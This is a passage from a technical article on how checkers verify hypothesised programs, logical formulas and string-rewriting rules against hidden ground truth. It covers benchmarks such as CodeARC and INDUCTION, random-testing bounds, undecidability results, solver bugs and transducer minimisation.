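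Tests also need to reject bad programs. Without quality control, a dummy program passed 18.5% of the *ProgramBench* tests on average. Software that flagged weak tests for rewriting reduced that share to 3.7%, and Yang and colleagues then deleted the tests that a dummy could still pass. Gou and colleagues ran their tests on deliberately broken circuits, such as one whose output arrived a clock cycle late, and every broken circuit failed at least one test.

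### CodeARC

CodeARC, the benchmark of hidden Python functions by Wei and colleagues, combines all of this with a limited budget. Of its 1,114 functions, 905 come from APPS, 131 from MBPP+ and 78 from HumanEval+, which are all collections of programming problems. The functions are 2 to 74 lines long and average 9.5 lines. The researchers removed the problem descriptions and made two versions of the benchmark, one that keeps informative function names such as `is_palindrome` and one that calls every function `solution`.

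A model starts with ten examples, whose inputs GPT-4o wrote and whose outputs come from running the function. It can then do two things:

- *Query the hidden function.* The model chooses an input and gets the output. It can see at most 30 examples in total, including the first ten.
- *Submit a program.* The differential tester, which the researchers call an oracle, either passes the program or returns an input on which it fails. The model gets two of these calls, so it can revise its program after one failure.

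The model succeeds if its final program passes the oracle. These are some of the 18 scores from 2025:

| Model | With function names | Without function names |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 59.5% | 52.7% |
| o1-mini | 53.2% | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.8% | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.0% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.0% | 4.8% |

These models are now several generations old, so the scores are only of historical interest. In November 2026 Chan and Cotterell published newer results, but only for open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The best of these, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 29.9% without function names when it chose its own queries and 41.5% when an algorithm chose them.

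Wei and colleagues checked the first program that o3-mini submitted for each function in both versions, 2,228 programs in all, against the ten initial examples and against the oracle. Of these, 1,506 (67.6%) fitted the examples, but only 866 (38.9%) passed the oracle. The remaining 640 programs that fitted the examples, or 42%, were wrong. For functions like these, a checker that used only the ten examples would therefore be wrong about roughly two in every five programs it accepted.

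Some of the 640 may have failed only because of conventions about errors, as in the example of the list with repeated lists. Wei and colleagues don't give a breakdown, so it is hard to know how many would matter to a user. But the oracle may also have missed some real differences, which would make 42% an underestimate.

The examples were still useful as a first filter. The remaining 722 programs failed on examples in the model's own prompt. The model couldn't run its code, so it used oracle calls to find mistakes that a much simpler check against those examples would have caught.

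A score on this benchmark also depends on how good the tester is, because a better tester would pass fewer programs. Mokav's ability to find differences depends on the language model behind it, so Chan and Cotterell used the same model throughout to keep their comparisons fair.

### Current models on larger targets

Recent benchmarks require much larger reconstructions. In *ProgramBench* and Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026), models rebuild entire programs without seeing the source code. The circuits of Gou and colleagues are particularly hard because they have memory. Their output depends on all the inputs since the last reset, so each test is a sequence of inputs, and there are far more sequences than single inputs.

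Gou and colleagues gave six current models 18 circuits, including processors, an image decoder and a network interface. In half of the 432 trials, the pins had no meaningful names, and 12.0% of the submitted circuits passed every hidden test. In the other half, the models also got a description of the circuit's purpose and of each pin, and 14.8% passed. GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed in 28 of their 72 trials, while the other four passed in two trials combined.

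Sixteen circuits scored above 99% without passing every test. The score is the share of clock cycles that belong to passed tests, so a few long tests of ordinary operation can outweigh many short tests of unusual situations. For example, GPT-6-Astra scored above 99% on the network circuit in all four attempts, but failed two tests of how the circuit answers address requests each time. In one attempt, 26 of the model's own experiments had shown no mismatch, but the hidden tests showed that a signal announcing packet headers never switched on and that a destination address was wrong when different kinds of traffic interacted.

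The model could have found these errors, because it was allowed to run the original circuit on any input the hidden tests used. But it mostly repeated ordinary transactions, on which a wrong circuit behaves the same as a right one. The number of experiments didn't predict success, as its correlation with the score was −0.10 across all trials.

### Why no checker can decide every case

A checker that could decide whether any two programs are equivalent could also decide whether any program eventually stops. To see why, take a program P and an input w, and write two small functions:

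- A ignores its input and returns 0.
- B ignores its input, runs P on w, throws away the result, and then returns 0.

If P stops on w, then B always returns 0, so A and B agree on every input. If P runs forever on w, B never returns anything, so they agree on no input. A program that could decide whether A and B are equivalent could therefore also decide whether P stops on w. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P and w, so no program can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of the function a program computes, except properties that all such functions have or that none have.

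The theorem rules out a method that works for all pairs of programs, but it is still possible to prove that some particular pairs are equivalent, and differences can be easy to confirm. If a candidate returns True for 1900 and the hidden function returns False, they are not equivalent. A failure is therefore conclusive, provided that the expected output is right and the mismatch isn't just a result of the time limit or a convention about errors. As Yang and colleagues point out, a program that passes may still differ from the original on untested inputs.

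### What random tests show

Passing tests cannot prove that a program is equivalent to the hidden function, but random tests can put a probable upper limit on how often it is wrong. A program that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the list rule that was wrong on 5% of inputs would pass with probability 0.95ⁿ.

The program passes with a probability of at least 5% only if

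ε ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

So after n tests without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n:

| Tests passed without a failure | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 95% means that a program with an error rate above the limit would pass less than 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that a particular program's error rate is below the limit, which also depends on how often the solver writes bad programs. The limit also assumes that the program was fixed before the checker drew the tests. A program chosen from many candidates needs a looser bound, such as the one Chan and Cotterell use.

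The leap-year program is wrong for 3 years out of every 400, or 0.75%. Testing ten random years from a 400-year cycle would miss the mistake 93% of the time, and testing 300 would miss it about 10% of the time. The checker would need to test 398 to have a 95% chance of catching it.

All this holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If the checker draws years between 1901 and 2099, the program will pass every test. The checker can correctly conclude that the program is rarely wrong on those years, but the program will still be wrong about 2100. The model chose the 26 experiments on the network circuit, so they weren't a random sample of traffic. Even a random sample of that size would have been consistent with an error rate of up to 11%.

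Chan and Cotterell used sets of 2 to 256 inputs from a language model to decide which programs counted as equivalent. With small sets, the differential tester often rejected programs that agreed with the hidden function on every input in the set. Agreement on larger sets was a better sign of correctness, but the tester could still pick inputs that the language model would rarely produce.

Differential testing finds more errors than random sampling because its inputs are chosen to expose them. But since those inputs are not a random sample, passing the test doesn't provide an estimate of the program's error rate. If resources allow, a checker should probably use both methods.

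### Proof in restricted languages

For some programs, a checker can do better than random sampling. The leap-year rule depends only on the remainder when the year is divided by 400, and so does any candidate built only from remainders by 4, 100 and 400. If two such functions agree on 400 consecutive years, they agree on every year. Testing those 400 years can therefore prove that a candidate is correct, whereas testing 398 random years gives a 95% chance of detecting one particular mistake.

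An SMT solver, a tool that decides whether a set of logical constraints can be satisfied together, can check whether a program matches the hidden function on every input without trying each one. The checker writes both as formulas, and the solver searches for a year on which they differ. For `year % 4 == 0`, it would return a counterexample such as 1900. For a correct program, it would report that no such year exists, which proves that the two are equivalent. In principle, this always works for whole-number formulas that use only addition, comparison and remainders by fixed numbers, but no method works for all formulas that can also multiply variables together.

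Loops and lists of unlimited length are also hard to handle. A common compromise is a bounded proof, in which the checker limits the size of the input and covers every input within that limit. For example, it might prove that two functions agree on all lists of up to five 8-bit numbers. That is over a trillion lists, far more than anyone would test one by one, but a program that fails only on lists of six items would still pass.

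Even where equivalence is decidable, proving it may take too much computation. A digital circuit has a finite number of states, so a checker could in theory compare two circuits completely. But 100 bits of memory allow 2¹⁰⁰ states, and the circuits in Gou and colleagues' benchmark have between 3,700 and 619,200 cells. When the researchers optimised their reference circuits, they checked each new version against the previous one by simulation and differential testing, which they note does not prove equivalence. Exact comparison is more practical for much simpler functions, such as the restricted string functions in *InductionBench*.

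## Evaluating logical formulas in finite worlds

A formula about a small set of objects is easier to check than a program, which usually has far too many possible inputs to test them all. If a checker is given every property of the objects and every relation between them, it can compute whether the formula is true of each object. The result is certain for those objects, but the formula may still be wrong about others.

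### A world with three objects

A predicate is a property or relation that holds for some objects and not for others. "Is red" is a one-place predicate and "is a parent of" is a two-place predicate. A finite world consists of a list of objects and the predicates that hold for them. For example, take a world with the objects 1, 2 and 3, in which

- P is true of 2 only, and
- R holds for the pairs (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 2) only.

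If R(x, y) holds, then y is an R-successor of x. For example, the objects could be web pages, with R meaning "links to" and P meaning "is in English". Page 1 links to pages 2 and 3, page 2 links only to itself, and page 3 links to no pages.

Logical formulas also contain quantifiers, written ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("for some"). Here are two formulas about an object x:

- *Every R-successor of x has P:* ∀y (R(x, y) → P(y))
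- *Some R-successor of x has P:* ∃y (R(x, y) ∧ P(y))

The arrow means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". To find a formula's extension in this world, the checker puts each object in the place of x and works out whether the result is true. Suppose the hidden rule gives the labels {2, 3}, meaning that it applies to 2 and 3 but not to 1:

| x | R-successors of x | Every one has P | Some one has P | Label |
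|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | no | yes | no |
| 2 | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | none | yes | no | yes |

The "every" formula is true of objects 2 and 3, which matches the labels. The "some" formula is true of objects 1 and 2, so it has one false positive (object 1) and one false negative (object 3).

The "every" formula is true of object 3 because object 3 has no R-successors, and therefore none that lack P. Similarly, in standard logic, it is true that all the links on a page without links lead to English pages. People might disagree about that claim when it is stated in English, and a judge model could accept or reject it.

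The two formulas differ on an object only if it has no R-successors, or if some of its R-successors have P and others don't. In a world where every object has exactly one R-successor, they have the same extension, so no check on that world could distinguish them.

### Grounding

A computer can evaluate a quantifier by writing out all its cases. In the three-object world, "for every y" becomes three statements joined by "and". For x = 1, the "every" formula becomes

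(R(1, 1) → P(1)) ∧ (R(1, 2) → P(2)) ∧ (R(1, 3) → P(3))

Logicians call this step grounding. An "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The first bracket is true because R(1, 1) is false. The second is true because P(2) is true. The third is false because R(1, 3) is true and P(3) is false, so the whole formula is false.

Similarly, "for some y" becomes three statements joined by "or", written ∨:

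(R(1, 1) ∧ P(1)) ∨ (R(1, 2) ∧ P(2)) ∨ (R(1, 3) ∧ P(3))

The middle bracket is true, so the "some" formula is true of object 1.

A checker can evaluate a formula without a solver if all the facts are given. An SMT solver such as Microsoft's Z3 is useful when some facts are unknown, or when the formula has blanks that must be filled so that the result fits the labels. Z3 can also search for an entire world in which two formulas have different truth values. For the "every" and "some" formulas, it could return a world with a single object and no R-successors.

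Evaluation time depends mainly on how deeply the quantifiers are nested. "Every R-successor of x has an S-successor with P" has a quantifier depth of 2, because the search for an S-successor happens inside the "every". In a world with 12 objects, there are 12 choices each for x, the R-successor and the S-successor, or 1,728 combinations. In general, evaluating a formula of depth d in a world with n objects can require checking up to n^(d+1) combinations, which is a billion for depth 2 and 1,000 objects.

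An efficient checker can often avoid most of this work. Whether an object has an S-successor that satisfies P doesn't depend on x, so the checker can compute this once per object and store the results. That reduces the 1,728 steps to 288.

Very long formulas can be hard to evaluate even in a tiny world. Suppose the only objects are the colours red, green and blue, and R holds between any two different colours. For a map of 50 countries, one can write a formula that starts with 50 "for some" quantifiers, one for each country's colour, and requires R between the colours of every two neighbours. The formula is true exactly if three colours are enough to give every two neighbours different colours. There are 3⁵⁰ ways to colour the map, about 7 × 10²³, and no known algorithm solves this problem in polynomial time for every map. Hypotheses about hidden rules are rarely that complicated.

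### Rules in logic programs

In a logic program, a hypothesis consists of one or more rules instead of a single formula. Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*, generate puzzles about trains, some of which are eastbound. The solver sees the colour, length and other properties of each train's cars and has to find out what makes a train eastbound. A possible answer in the language Prolog is

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, yellow).`

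*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) explains that a rule like this can be read as a formula with "for every" in front of each variable: for every T and C, if train T has car C and C is yellow, then T is eastbound.

To check the rule, Helff and colleagues combine it with the facts about the trains and run a Prolog query for each example. For the query `eastbound(train0)`, the interpreter works backwards from the conclusion. It looks for a car that belongs to `train0`, checks whether the car is yellow, and tries the next car if it isn't. The rule passes if the query succeeds for every positive example and fails for every negative one.

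The rule alone doesn't establish whether a train without a yellow car is eastbound. Helff and colleagues therefore use the closed-world assumption, under which anything the interpreter cannot derive is false.

The evaluation checks whether each hypothesis is valid Prolog, whether it classifies every example correctly, and what share of the examples it gets right. Models usually wrote valid Prolog but often got the logic wrong.

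Partial scores can be misleading if the examples are unbalanced. Gandarela de Souza and colleagues count how many positive and negative examples a theory entails, then combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect theory. In their simplest type of problem, the datasets had on average 23.6 positive examples and 4.8 negative ones. With that mix, a theory that entailed every example would fail an all-or-nothing check but have a precision of 83%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of about 0.91.

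Better negative examples also help. Helff and colleagues can generate "mirror" examples, in which a negative train is a copy of a positive one except for the facts that matter to the hidden rule. If the rule is about yellow cars, the copy might have a red car in place of a yellow one. A solver then can't separate the two trains by an accidental difference, such as their number of cars.

### The INDUCTION benchmark

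*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests whether models can find first-order formulas, such as ones about R-successors. (The similarly named *InductionBench* is about string functions.) All the problems use the one-place predicates P and Q and the two-place predicates R and S. A model sees several worlds in which every object is labeled, and has to write one formula that matches the labels in all of them. The formula language has no names for particular objects, so a model cannot list the ones with positive labels.

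In 375 of the problems, the model receives every fact about 4 to 10 worlds, most of which have 5 to 12 objects. Its formula passes only if it labels every object in every world correctly.

Random worlds might let many wrong formulas pass, so Batzoglou assembled about 1,500 rival formulas. These were simple shortcuts, altered versions of the reference formulas (for example, with one condition missing), and more complicated formulas. While building a problem, he added a world only if it eliminated at least one rival that had fitted all the earlier worlds. He also discarded problems that a formula without quantifiers or part of the reference formula could solve.

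Another 200 problems are contrastive. Each has seven or eight "yes" worlds, where the formula must match the labels exactly, and two or three "no" worlds, where it must get at least one label wrong. The labels in a "no" world come from a tempting but wrong rule. For example, suppose the hidden rule is the "every" formula and every object in the "yes" worlds has exactly one R-successor. The "some" formula would fit these worlds too. The three-object world with the labels {1, 2} could serve as a "no" world. The "some" formula fails there because it matches those labels exactly, and the "every" formula passes because it gives {2, 3}.

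Most wrong formulas would get a label wrong in a "no" world anyway, so these worlds are useful only against the particular shortcuts they target. GPT-5.2 matched a "no" world in 0.5% of the contrastive problems, but failed to match a "yes" world in 17%. Weaker models used the shortcuts more often, and Grok4.3 did so in 20% of the problems.

(In the remaining 200 problems, some facts are hidden, which requires a different check.)

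These are some of the results:

| System | Full observation | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Grok4 | 50.7% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.7% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.4% | 78.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| General Z3 search | 48.8% | 82.0% |
| Specialised Z3 search | 65.9% | not reported |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, this version of Grok4 from July 2025, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 2026. All are older than GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so current models would probably do better.

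Grok4 returned no usable formula for about 11% of the fully observed problems, and Batzoglou counted these as wrong. When it did return a formula, it was right about 57% of the time. Its accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. It solved all of the simplest problems, which have a quantifier depth of 1, but 43% of the medium ones and 16% of the hardest.

Models did better on the contrastive problems, even though these have an extra condition. One possible reason is that Batzoglou deliberately chose "yes" worlds that a few shortcuts would fit, which can make those worlds easier to match with simple formulas. He therefore warns against treating a contrastive score as a direct measure of how often a model found the hidden rule.

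The Z3 searches had 30 minutes per problem. The general search tries patterns of up to two quantifiers followed by a combination of "and" and "or", and uses Z3 to choose predicates that make the formula match every label. The specialised search starts with patterns that are common among the benchmark's own reference formulas, so some of its advantage comes from information about the typical form of the answers that the models didn't have.

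### Replacing "every" with "some"

The most common mistake was to replace "every" with "some". For example, if the hidden rule was "every R-successor of x has an S-successor with P", a model might answer "some R-successor of x has P", which also drops the S-successor.

Batzoglou counted such mistakes in the problems with hidden facts. Among the problems whose reference formula contains "every", he looked at the answers that were either wrong or much longer than the reference. Of these answers, 81% of GPT-5.2's, 74% of Gemini 3's and 70% of Grok4's used only "some".

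Models also had trouble with "every" when they could see all the facts. GPT-5.2 found a reasonably short correct formula for 41% of the problems whose reference formula uses only "some", but for only 10% of those whose reference formula also uses "every". For Grok4, the figures were 74% and 35%. Part of this gap may come from other differences between the two groups of problems, such as how deeply the quantifiers are nested.

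Other answers kept the "every" but got another part of the rule wrong. In one problem, the hidden rule was again "every R-successor of x has an S-successor with P". GPT-5.2 answered "every R-successor of x has Q", which fitted one of the worlds but failed in the others.

In English, such an answer can sound nearly right, and a judge that gives partial credit might reasonably award some because the answer correctly includes R-successors as a relevant factor. The checker only identifies which objects have the wrong label, but it does so without error, and a solver could use that list to repair the formula.

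### What a pass guarantees

If a formula passes, it gives the right label to every object in every listed world. This is stronger than passing a random sample of tests, because every object in those worlds has been tested and there is no error rate to estimate.

The guarantee doesn't extend to any other world. In the three-object world, the formula ∃y R(y, x), or "x is an R-successor of something", also picks out {2, 3}, so it passes, although it is a different rule that doesn't mention P. If we add an object 4 that lacks P and let R also hold for (2, 4), "Every R-successor of x has P" picks out {3, 4}, while ∃y R(y, x) picks out {2, 3, 4}.

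If the checker has the reference formula, it can compare the two formulas on many more worlds. With only P and R, there are 12 possible facts about three objects, and so 2¹², or 4,096, possible worlds. With the four predicates in *INDUCTION* and eight objects, there are 144 possible facts and 2¹⁴⁴ worlds. No computer could list them all, but Z3 can search for a world where the formulas differ, as it can search for a difference between the leap-year programs. If Z3 shows that no such world exists, the result is a bounded proof, because the formulas might still differ in a world with nine objects.

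Checking small worlds is enough to show that some formulas are equivalent. If two formulas use only the properties P and Q, without R, S or equality, only four kinds of object matter: those with both properties, only P, only Q, or neither. Extra objects of the same kind don't affect whether such a formula is true. So if the two formulas agree in all worlds of up to four objects, they agree in every world.

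No such shortcut works for all formulas with relations like R. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of first-order formulas, whether they agree in all finite worlds. A checker could go through the worlds in order of size and would eventually find any difference, but if the formulas were equivalent, it might search forever.

### Infinite domains

Grounding doesn't work if a world has infinitely many objects, because "for every y" would become an infinitely long formula. For example, Euclid proved that for every whole number there is a larger prime, but a computer couldn't establish this by checking numbers one at a time. It can find a larger prime for any particular number, but there are always more numbers to check. It couldn't refute the statement this way either, since failing to find a larger prime might only mean that it hadn't searched far enough.

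Solvers can find proofs too, but not in every case. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order formula, whether it is true in all worlds, including infinite ones. A checker that goes through all possible proofs will eventually confirm that two equivalent formulas are equivalent, but if they aren't, it might search forever, which is the opposite of Trakhtenbrot's problem for finite worlds.

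Testing more finite worlds doesn't always uncover a counterexample, even when one exists. For example, one can state that if R is transitive (whenever R holds from a to b and from b to c, it also holds from a to c) and never holds from an object to itself, then some object has no R-successor. This is true in every finite world with at least one object. But it is false of the whole numbers if R means "is less than", because every whole number has a larger one.

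When a solver like Z3 works with quantifiers over an infinite domain, it may return "unknown" or run out of time. Neither outcome is evidence that the hypothesis is wrong. A checker that treats "unknown" as a failure will reject some correct hypotheses, and one that treats it as a pass will accept some wrong ones, so it is better to report these cases separately.

### Faults in the checker

The discussion so far assumes that the checker reads and evaluates the formula correctly and has the right labels, but any of these assumptions can be wrong.

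People sometimes write ∀y R(x, y) → P(y) without brackets around the part after ∀y. This could mean that every R-successor of x has P, or that if x has R to everything, then y has P, where y is some object that the formula doesn't specify. Batzoglou avoids this ambiguity by requiring brackets around every operation and exactly one unspecified variable, x. Most of the models he tested made almost no errors with this syntax.

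A formula can also be valid but mean something the model didn't intend. Prolog variables start with a capital letter or an underscore. If a model writes

`eastbound(train) :- has_car(train, C), car_color(C, yellow).`

then `train` is the name of one particular object. The rule is valid Prolog, but it has no consequences for `train0` or `train1`, so it fails. A person or a judge model would probably guess what the model meant and accept it. Whether that would be a mistake depends on whether the test is meant to measure finding the rule or writing it in Prolog.

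*Time limits and recursion.* Evaluating a formula in worlds as small as those in *INDUCTION* is fast enough that a time limit rarely matters. But in Prolog, a recursive rule, which refers to itself, can keep the interpreter running forever. Gandarela de Souza and colleagues therefore remove recursive rules from a model's theory before evaluating it. Several of their problem types have hidden rules that are recursive, so a model could write the correct theory and have a rule it needs removed.

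Solvers such as Z3 can have bugs, which researchers look for by fuzzing, or running the solvers on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In *Typed Template Fuzzing*, Maltsis and Winterer (2026) did this for six months and found 19 new bugs in Z3 and 20 in cvc5, another SMT solver. In one case, Z3 wrongly reported that a formula had a solution. The formula simplifies to the claim that two whole numbers have a product of 6.95232, which is impossible. Z3's developers quickly fixed the bug.

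*Once4All* (2025) describes a fuzzing tool that found four bugs that made the solvers Z3 or cvc5 give wrong answers, and six that made them return invalid solutions. Three of the bugs it found in Z3, not necessarily among these ten, had gone unnoticed for over six years. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing also exposed wrong verdicts in several commercial equivalence checkers, which some hardware companies rely on to approve chip designs.

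These bugs are probably a small risk for finite worlds. The wrong answer about 6.95232 came from a formula that mixed whole numbers, real numbers and a cosine, while grounding produces only simple combinations of true and false. If Z3 fills in the blanks of a formula, an ordinary evaluator can also easily check the result against all the labels, as Batzoglou's did for every formula that the symbolic searches found. An answer that no solution exists is harder to verify and requires a proof that can be checked, or at least a second solver.

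A bug in the evaluator can produce wrong labels, like the faulty rule code in *A2RBench*. Suppose an evaluator wrongly treated "every R-successor of x has P" as false when x has no R-successors. In the three-object world, it would produce the labels {2} instead of {2, 3}. A model that evaluated the "every" formula correctly would reject it because it doesn't fit these labels, and would look for another rule. The reference formula would still pass if the designers tested it with the same evaluator.

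An independent check can reveal such errors. In *JustLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated 7,000 puzzles in which a model reads premises and decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. This is deduction rather than rule induction, but the labels can have the same errors. The puzzles use propositional logic, which has no quantifiers, so a program can solve each one with a truth table that lists every combination of true and false.

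For example, one puzzle has three premises:

- Either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark.
- If relics are artifacts, then fertilizers contain phosphorus.
- If dogs can bark, then fertilizers contain phosphorus.

There are three basic claims, so the table has eight rows. All the premises are true in three rows, and "fertilizers contain phosphorus" is true in all three, so the answer is "true".

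The audit program checked each puzzle's label using the puzzle's stored logical structure, not the code that generated it. It confirmed 6,972 of the 7,000 labels. The other 28, or 0.4%, are too few to affect most comparisons between models. The two best models tested, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 88.8% and 82.0%.

A puzzle can have a correct label and still not require logic. Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple rule that checks whether the statement contains a negation and whether its wording appears among the premises. This rule does no reasoning, but it labeled 71.8% of the test puzzles correctly, compared with 65.6% for GPT-4o. Being right for the wrong reason is much easier with only three possible answers than in *INDUCTION*, where a formula has to reproduce the labels of dozens of objects.

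## Comparing string-rewriting rules with the true rule exactly

A checker can't compare two string rules by trying every string, because there are infinitely many. For some simple kinds of rule, it can instead convert both rules into small machines in a standard form. The rules agree on every string exactly when the two machines are identical.

### Finite-state transducers

A finite-state transducer is a machine that reads a string one letter at a time and writes another string. It has a fixed number of states, and its current state is its only record of what it has read. A table lists what to write and which state comes next for each combination of state and letter.

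Suppose the rule is to replace every "ab" with "c" in strings of a's and b's. Whether to write an a depends on the next letter, so when the transducer reads an a in its first state, it writes nothing and moves to a second state. If a b comes next, it writes c and returns to the first state. If another a comes next, it writes one a and stays in the second state. If the string ends while it is in the second state, it writes the a it held back. This transducer is subsequential, which means that it has at most one possible move for each letter in each state and can add some output at the end.

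Two states are enough for this rule, however long the string is. By contrast, no subsequential transducer can reverse strings of arbitrary length, because it would have to store the whole string before writing anything. A deterministic machine that can move back and forth over its input can reverse them. Such two-way machines compute exactly the regular functions, which include the subsequential functions.

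### Rules that depend on a short window

*InductionBench* uses three of the simplest classes of subsequential function. In each, what happens to a letter depends on the letter itself and on the k − 1 symbols before it, so k is the size of the window:

- In an input strictly local (ISL) function, those symbols are the last k − 1 letters of the input.
- In a left output strictly local (L-OSL) function, they are the last k − 1 symbols of the output so far.
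- A right output strictly local (R-OSL) function works like an L-OSL function, but reads the string from right to left.

Hua and colleagues use only rules that replace or delete a letter. They write "a becomes b after b" as b ∘ a → b. Letters that match no rule stay the same.

This rule has k = 2, and "after b" could refer to the input or the output. On the string baa, the first a becomes b either way. The second a comes after an a in the input, so under the ISL reading it stays a and the result is bba. But the output so far ends in b, so under the OSL reading the second a changes too, and the result is bbb.

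A transducer for either reading needs two states. It starts in state 1 and moves to state 2 when the preceding symbol is b:

| State | Letter read | ISL reading | OSL reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | write a, stay in 1 | write a, stay in 1 |
| 1 | b | write b, go to 2 | write b, go to 2 |
| 2 | a | write b, go to 1 | write b, stay in 2 |
| 2 | b | write b, stay in 2 | write b, stay in 2 |

The tables differ in one entry, but the functions are very different. Under the OSL reading, the transducer never leaves state 2, so every letter after the first b becomes b.

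A larger window would not make the ISL function OSL or the OSL function ISL. The ISL function outputs bbbb for both bbbb and bbba, but a following a changes after bbbb and not after bbba, so the output so far doesn't determine whether it changes. For the OSL function, whether an a changes can depend on a b arbitrarily far back in the input.

### Reducing a rule to its smallest transducer

The standard form exists because of what Hua and colleagues call tails. Suppose a transducer has read the string w. The tails of w describe what the function f does with every possible continuation:

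TAILS(w) = {(y, v) : f(wy) = uv}

Here y is a continuation, u is the longest prefix shared by the outputs for all strings starting with w, and v is the rest of the output. Under the ISL reading, the tails of b include (a, b), because an a that comes next adds a b. The tails of a include (a, a).

A transducer can use one state for two strings with the same tails, since it can treat them alike from then on, but it needs separate states for strings whose tails differ. The smallest transducer therefore has exactly one state for each distinct set of tails. Because tails depend only on the function, all correct descriptions of it reduce to the same smallest transducer, apart from the names of the states.

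To find this transducer, a checker can take any subsequential transducer for the function and do the following:

1. Remove states that no input can reach.
2. Move output as early as possible. If everything the transducer could write from some state begins with the same symbol, it should write that symbol on the way into the state.
3. Merge states that have the same tails.

This settles the earlier example of two rules that Hua and colleagues present as equivalent. The short rule changes a to b after b, and the long one does so after ab or bb. A transducer with seven states can apply either rule by tracking the last two letters (nothing yet, a, b, aa, ab, ba or bb). For the short rule, these merge into two states, depending on whether the last letter was b. For the long rule, they merge into three, because the start of the string needs its own state. A b in first position doesn't change an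 a that follows it, but a later b does. Equivalent rules would merge into the same number of states, so these two rules are different. The checker can also run the two transducers side by side and search for the shortest input on which they disagree, which is ba.

The same method works for regular expressions, which describe sets of strings. For example, (ab)\*a means any number of ab's followed by an a, and a(ba)\* means an a followed by any number of ba's. A checker can turn each expression into a finite automaton, which reads a string and accepts or rejects it. The checker then makes the automaton deterministic, so that each letter leads from a state to only one next state, and merges equivalent states. Both expressions reduce to the same three-state automaton, so they describe the same strings (a, aba, ababa and so on). The result is exact, but computing it can take a lot of time and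 memory, because making an automaton with n states deterministic can produce up to 2ⁿ states.

### Where exact comparison breaks down

The smallest transducer is unique because the outputs are ordinary strings. Strings form a monoid, which is a collection of things that one can join together, and so do numbers under addition. For some monoids, a smallest transducer may not exist or may not be unique. Aristote (2024), in *Active Learning of Deterministic Transducers with Outputs in Arbitrary Monoids*, works out which monoids allow a unique smallest transducer.

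A nondeterministic transducer can have several moves for the same letter, and so several outputs for the same string. Griffiths proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide equivalence for all such transducers, and the same is true of programs in general.

Some nondeterministic transducers still produce only one output per input. For example, such a transducer can move the last letter of a string to the front by guessing that letter at the start and abandoning the attempt if the guess is wrong. Equivalence is decidable for these transducers, but a checker can't just minimize two of them and compare the results, because there may be several minimal machines. *Nondeterministic functional transducer inference algorithm* (2020) argues that, because each input determines its output, learning will still converge to some minimal transducer equivalent to the hidden one.

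Equivalence is also decidable for regular functions. *Transducers with origin information* (2013) uses a stricter definition of equivalence, which also requires each output letter to come from the same input position. This makes it possible to encode the function as a regular language and use existing methods for automata. But it can treat two rules as different even if they always give the same output. For example, copying and reversing give the same output on strings containing only a's, but copying takes the first output letter from the start of the input, while reversing takes it from the end.

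### Which examples are enough

An exact check is a fair test only if the examples determine the hidden rule. In 1967 Gold proposed identification in the limit as a way to study when they do. A learner receives examples one at a time and gives a hypothesis after each. It succeeds if, from some point on, its hypothesis is correct and never changes. Gold showed that no learner can do this for every regular language if it sees only strings that belong to the language. However many strings it has seen, the language could contain just those strings or infinitely many more. Input–output pairs are more informative, because each pair also rules out every other output for that input.

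A characteristic sample specifies how many examples a learner needs, which Gold's definition doesn't. Markowska and Heinz (2025) call a dataset a characteristic sample for a learning algorithm and a target if the algorithm returns an accurate representation of the target from any data that include the dataset. Adding more correct examples to such a sample therefore never makes the result wrong. *Output Strictly Local Functions* (Chandlee, Eyraud and Heinz, 2015) gives an algorithm that provably learns any OSL function in polynomial time from a polynomial amount of data, and similar results exist for ISL functions.

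For an ISL function, Hua and colleagues use a simple characteristic sample, which consists of all strings of up to k letters with their outputs. If the rule is "b becomes a after ba", k is 3 and the letters are a and b, the sample has 15 strings, including the empty one, and the rule changes only bab.

These strings are enough for rules that replace or delete letters, because the learner can find what happens to the last letter of a string by comparing the output with the output for the same string without that letter. For example, if b → b and ba → bb, adding a to the input added b to the output, so a becomes b after b. Once the learner has done this for every window of up to k letters, it can work out the output for any string. A program to do this would be only a few lines long.

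The learner has to know what kind of window it is looking at, though. For "a becomes b after b", the sample is:

a → a, b → b, aa → aa, ab → ab, ba → bb, bb → bb

These six pairs are the same under the ISL and OSL readings, and they are a characteristic sample for both. A learner that assumes an ISL function with k = 2 will predict bba for baa, and one that assumes an OSL function will predict bbb. Each is guaranteed to be right if its assumption is right, but the data don't show which assumption is right. The value of k matters too. If the window could be three letters long, the hidden rule might also change an a after ba, and no two-letter string would reveal it.

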